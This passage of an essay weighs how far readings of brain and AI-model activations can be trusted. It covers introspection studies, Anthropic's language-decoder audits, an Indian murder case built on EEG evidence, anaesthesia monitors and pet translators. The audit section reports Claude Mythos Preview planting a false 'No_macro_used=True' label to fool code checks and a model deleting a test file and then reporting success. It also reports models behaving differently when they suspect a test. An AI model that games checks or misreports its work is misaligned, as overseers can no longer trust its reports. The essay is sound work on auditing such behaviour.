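A decoder that receives no context needs a different version of this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their decoder the same prompt with every activation, so there is no context to swap, and the bias is in the decoder's weights. Researchers could still add a false hint to the prompt, such as that the activation came from a cookery lesson, and see whether the description shifts toward food. With an activation oracle, the question itself can act as the hint. An auditor who asks "Why does the model suspect a test?" has already told the oracle that the model suspects one.

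Another way to test patients is to have a relative tell them one of 20 short stories while the operators are out of the room and the software is off. The patient then has to say which story it was. The operators or the language model could only get the answer right by guessing, with a one-in-20 chance.

### How well people know their own minds

Even if every test shows that an answer comes from the patient, the answer may be wrong, because healthy people often misreport what is going on in their minds.

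*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time, but said they had chosen based on quality. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

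Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain themselves with common-sense theories they already hold and would apply to anyone. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only read about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants, including the wrong ones. Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair because the true cause was visible only by comparing groups of people, which no single participant could do.

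In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson's team showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the team calls *choice blindness*. Some who missed a swap praised features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

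In the most famous case, a surgeon had cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. With his left hand, which the right half controls, the patient picked out a picture of a shovel. The left half had no information about the snow, so when they asked him why he chose the shovel, he explained that one needs it to clean out a chicken shed.

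All three cases concern reasons for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought people do have private knowledge of what they are feeling, noticing or planning. A patient's answer to "Are you in pain?" is therefore much better evidence than her answer to "Why did you refuse the treatment?" Horikawa's volunteers rated how closely a caption matched what they had perceived, and those ratings are also better evidence than explanations of choices, though memory could still distort them.

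### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Language models sometimes explain their answers in ways that don't match how they produced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

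In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their internal state. He added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. This is a known-answer trial in which the model has to do the decoding. A vector for "bread" might make a model talk about bread without any self-knowledge, so Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength, and it made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can sometimes describe their own activations without being trained to, though they found supervised training much more effective.

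Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So the model seems to judge what it intended by checking its earlier activations as well as the text, which is a real form of access to its own state. But anyone who can edit those activations can make the model claim it intended something it did not.

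Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders gives a stricter criterion. A model's report about itself is informative only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer with the same outside evidence. Felix Binder's team applied this criterion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained each model to predict features of its own answers, and trained other models to predict the same features from records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on harder ones with long answers.

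Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Binder's models, unlike these, had been trained to predict their own behaviour, which may explain the different result, although the tasks also differed.

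One could apply the same criterion to the blackmail transcript, in which an NLA's description suggested an unspoken suspicion of a test. Suppose a researcher later shows Claude the transcript and asks whether it had suspected a test, and Claude says yes. Another company's model, given the same transcript, might also say that Claude must have been suspicious, because the story looks contrived. If both models agree with the NLA's descriptions equally often across many transcripts, Claude's answers add nothing to what any reader could guess. Claude's answers would be stronger evidence if they tracked changes researchers made to the strength of the suspicion in its activations, while the other model's answers, based only on the text, stayed the same.

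## Readings acted on in clinics, courts, consumer products and model audits

People often have to act on a reading before anyone has settled whether it is right. Engineers who followed up one reading found a fault in a model's training data, and another reading helped convict a woman of murder.

### An English prompt answered in Russian

The clearest success concerns the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic discusses the case in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing. At the word "sitting", which came before "vodka", the reading described a message "in broken English, likely translated from Russian". (The system card calls the tool an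 activation oracle, but like an NLA it took no questions and wrote free-form descriptions.)

The word "vodka" can't explain that reading, because a language model's activation at one word contains nothing about later words. The model also answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". An SAE feature for Russia became active earlier than the reading, at "next", but it was derived from the same activations and could share the reading's mistakes.

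The decisive check was in the training data. The researchers had predicted that they would find translated prompts with untranslated answers, which would teach a model to look for a user's "real" language, and they did. The prediction was specific enough that it could have turned out false. Anyone can see an English prompt with a Russian answer in the data, without trusting an NLA or having any view on what Claude believes.

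The model's Russian answers to English prompts were already a reason to look for training examples with the same mismatch. The NLA readings added the idea that the prompts were translations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would otherwise have thought of a question that led them to it. But a large dataset contains many faults, so a determined search may find one that fits a wrong theory. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the switch to Russian.

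### A false label for a grader

Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, received a training task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. Its written output never mentioned grading, but the NLA's descriptions of that variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

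The best support for this reading is the script itself. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the variable an apparent attempt to fool automated checks, and a false statement that the program ignores has no other obvious use. But the describing model could have inferred this from the variable's name, which the activations presumably contained. Anthropic did not test whether any thought of a grader affected the script.

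A second case has less support. Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. SAE features suggested that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the NLA because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the same describing model wrote every description, and the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests. The describing model could have picked up the word "reward" and mentioned grading repeatedly as a result.

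Neither case has a counterpart to the faulty training data, though researchers could look for one. If the model writes false labels to fool graders, the labels should be more common in tasks whose graders search the script's text than in tasks whose graders only run it. Anthropic could count the labels without an NLA.

Auditors risk accusing a model of deceit too quickly. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of its tool's answer of 492, features related to deception first led its auditors to suspect it had done so deliberately. The attribution graph then pointed to a more innocent explanation.

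Missing a real suspicion also misleads auditors, since a model that behaves well partly because it suspects a test will look safer than it is. When Anthropic suppressed an early Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, it found moderately more misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse.

### A murder conviction in India

In June 2008, in *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*, an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma and her husband of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, and sentenced both to life in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS) test. Sharma agreed to the test and wore 32 electrodes, according to Wooster. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes investigators reading out statements that implicated her while the system recorded her EEG. She said nothing for an hour, according to a New York Times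 account quoted in Reason's *Brain Scans Used to Convict Woman of Murder in India*. The judge accepted the investigator's claim that the results showed "experiential knowledge" of committing the murder, not just of hearing about it. Sharma maintained that she was innocent.

The system's inventors said it could distinguish memories of doing something from memories of witnessing it, but they had published no peer-reviewed evidence. According to a government answer to the Parliament of India, India's forensic directorate set up a committee to review the technology in May 2007, then dissolved it a month before the verdict. Finding Dulcinea reports that the committee, led by the head of a national neuroscience institute, found a "sub-optimal scientific basis" for using such tests in court.

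One state laboratory reported that it had tested more than 75 suspects and witnesses and that at least ten had confessed. The confessions are poor evidence that the machine is accurate, because a suspect who believes it works may confess even if it doesn't.

A proper trial would need some people who had carried out a mock crime and others who had only heard a detailed account of it. Suspects have usually heard at least such an account, since the police have told them what they are accused of. Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, took the first step in validating a related EEG test by comparing its results with people's known involvement in real incidents. Their test could also return "indeterminate", as a forensic decoder should be able to.

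The Bombay High Court later released both defendants on bail. Murphy (2009) reports in *Update on Indian BEOS case* that the court found no real evidence that the husband had conspired, and that the court thought someone might have planted the arsenic on Sharma. Neither bail order mentioned the brain test.

Test results that favored the accused also influenced courts. Stanford Law School's *Can A Machine Read Your Mind?* describes a case in which a court freed two priests and a nun on bail after BEOS tests showed "no memory of the killing". An error in such a test could lead a court to release a murderer.

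The Supreme Court of India ruled in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that it is unconstitutional to give anyone such a test against their will. Even when the person consents, the results are not admissible, but courts may admit material that investigators discover using them. The three state laboratories examined 227 people in 2008, 136 in 2009, 78 in 2010 and two in the figures for 2011. The ruling probably contributed to the fall, but the numbers were already dropping and one laboratory had lost its only expert.

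The ruling was more about rights than accuracy, but it treats a reading much as the engineers treated theirs. If a suspect's brain test leads the police to a buried weapon, a court can examine the weapon as evidence without trusting the test.

### Monitoring awareness during surgery

Anaesthetists have used the *bispectral index* (BIS) since the 1990s to help judge whether a patient is unconscious. Sensors on the forehead record EEG, and a proprietary formula turns it into a number from 0 (no brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). During surgery, anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60.

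*Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (Myles, Leslie and colleagues, 2004) compared BIS with routine care in 2,463 patients at high risk of waking. Two patients in the BIS group were aware during surgery, compared with 11 in the routine-care group. *Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness in a High-Risk Surgical Population* (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2011) compared BIS with an alarm that sounds when the patient's breath contains too little anaesthetic gas. Definite awareness occurred in 7 of 2,861 patients with BIS (0.24%) and 2 of 2,852 with the gas alarm (0.07%). BIS did better than routine care, but not better than an alarm that uses no signal from the brain. Both trials counted only patients who remembered waking, so they would have missed anyone who woke and forgot.

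A more worrying fault is that paralysis alone can lower BIS scores. In *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2015), a known-answer trial, Peter Schuller's team gave ten people paralysing drugs without any anaesthetic. The volunteers were awake throughout, but their scores fell, in some cases into the range for surgery, with a low of 44. The formula evidently relies partly on muscle activity as a sign of wakefulness. Surgeons often need patients paralysed, and a paralysed patient who wakes can't move to show that the monitor is wrong.

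### Translators for pets

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, had applied for a patent on a system for translating animal sounds. The system would combine an animal's sounds, behaviour and physiological signals to infer its emotional state, then match that state to a meaning in human language. Baidu said the project was still at the research stage. A patent application describes how an invention should work but need not report its accuracy.

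The final step can easily lead to confabulation. If the system detects that a cat is agitated and outputs "Don't leave me alone", it has added a cause and a request that it never detected. Outputting "Agitated" would be more accurate, though it would make the product less interesting.

Apps such as MeowTalk already turn a meow into a short phrase. The published accuracy figures mostly come from laboratory classifiers with a much easier task. *Automatic Classification of Cat Vocalizations Emitted in Different Contexts* (Ntalampiras, Ludovico and colleagues, 2019) sorted the meows of 21 cats into three situations with about 96% accuracy: waiting for food, being brushed, or being alone in an unfamiliar place. An app used at home has to handle other cats, background noise and many more situations, so that figure is little evidence of how accurate the app's phrases are.

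Owners' satisfaction is weak evidence too, because they can see when the bowl is empty and will probably accept any translation that fits. Developers could test this by secretly giving half their users translations of another cat's meow. If those users were just as satisfied, their satisfaction would not depend on the app translating their own cat's meow correctly.

### Why a good story is convincing

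The psychologist Bertram Forer ran much the same test on people in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same written sketch, which each student took to be about them. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

Forer's sketch was vague enough to suit almost anyone, whereas decoders often give details. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the amount of text affects trust. People read a language model's explanation of an answer and judged how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

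In *Empirical neuroenchantment* (2014), Sabrina Ali, Michael Lifshitz and Amir Raz told students that a crude mock scanner could read their thoughts, then used a magic trick to make it appear to work. Most of the students found the technology plausible, including some who had studied the limits of brain imaging. Because the machine appeared to get the answers right, their belief was partly reasonable, and the experiment shows the effect of an impressive demonstration more than the effect of fluent output.

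Zhang and colleagues warn that people rate reconstructed images higher when they look natural. Nobody seems to have measured how much a natural look raises trust in a brain decoder. Researchers could pass the same decoded numbers through a crude image generator and a photorealistic one, then ask people to bet on what the volunteer had imagined. If people bet more after seeing the photorealistic image but didn't win more often, its realism would be misleading them.

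### How sure one needs to be

The evidence a reading needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. Let F be the cost of acting on a false reading and M the cost of ignoring a true one. If p is the probability that the reading is true, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

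| Reading | Action | F : M | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model thinks the user is Russian | Search the training data | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| The suspect remembers the murder | Convict her | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| The patient may be awake | Check the anaesthetic | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| The patient is unconscious | Reduce the anaesthetic | 50 : 1 | 98% |
| The cat is content | Cancel a visit to the vet | 20 : 1 | 95% |

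One monitor supplies both readings about the patient, so no single accuracy figure can establish that it is good enough for surgery. Likewise, in an audit, a weak hint of deception can justify an hour of investigation, but a company would need far stronger evidence before relying on a clean NLA report to decide that a model is safe to release.

For the murder suspect, suppose the other evidence gives a 20% chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 4. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would require a test result at least 40 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent. If a test detected 90% of murderers and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent people, a positive result would be only 9 times as likely if she is guilty, which would raise the probability of guilt to 69%. The judge could not know whether BEOS was even that accurate without error rates measured under realistic conditions.

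### Rules for researchers and auditors

Zhang and colleagues propose ten things that a study decoding mental images should report:

| Report | To catch |
|---|---|
| Scores with the wrong scan, including one from the same category | Pictures that come from the prior |
| Results for categories absent from training | Sorting into familiar categories |
| Separate scores for visual detail and meaning, and how the wrong options were chosen | One good score hiding a bad one |
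| How vividly volunteers imagine things | Differences between people mistaken for differences between decoders |
| Whether the generator can redraw a picture from its true numbers | Blaming the decoder for the generator's limits |
| How far training and test pictures overlap | Predictions that collapse onto a few types |
| How many outputs were generated and how examples were chosen | Picking the best picture afterwards |
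| Whether each period of imagining stayed whole when the data were split | Pieces of one episode in both training and test sets |
| Whether the image was held in mind, recalled or invented | Memory presented as imagination |
| Whether eyes were open or closed, for EEG and its magnetic equivalent | Decoding the eyelids |

The list is a proposal, not an established standard. Zhang and colleagues set the first four items before trying the list on ten studies and added the other six while doing so. None of the studies reported every item in a form readers could fully check, and none reported the generator's limits or the overlap between training and test pictures. Some were published before these problems were widely known. The list covers only what a paper discloses, so a study could report all ten items and still have a poor decoder.

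Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and looking for support from independent methods before fully trusting them. Reading for themes fits the evidence that claims about a text's themes are right more often than claims about its details. It offers less protection against a describing model that adds the same false theme to every text on a subject, so looking for independent support is the more important part of the advice. NLAs also write hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. Auditors have to choose which passages to examine, and if they choose only those that already seem suspicious, they will learn little about how often the same themes appear in innocent ones.
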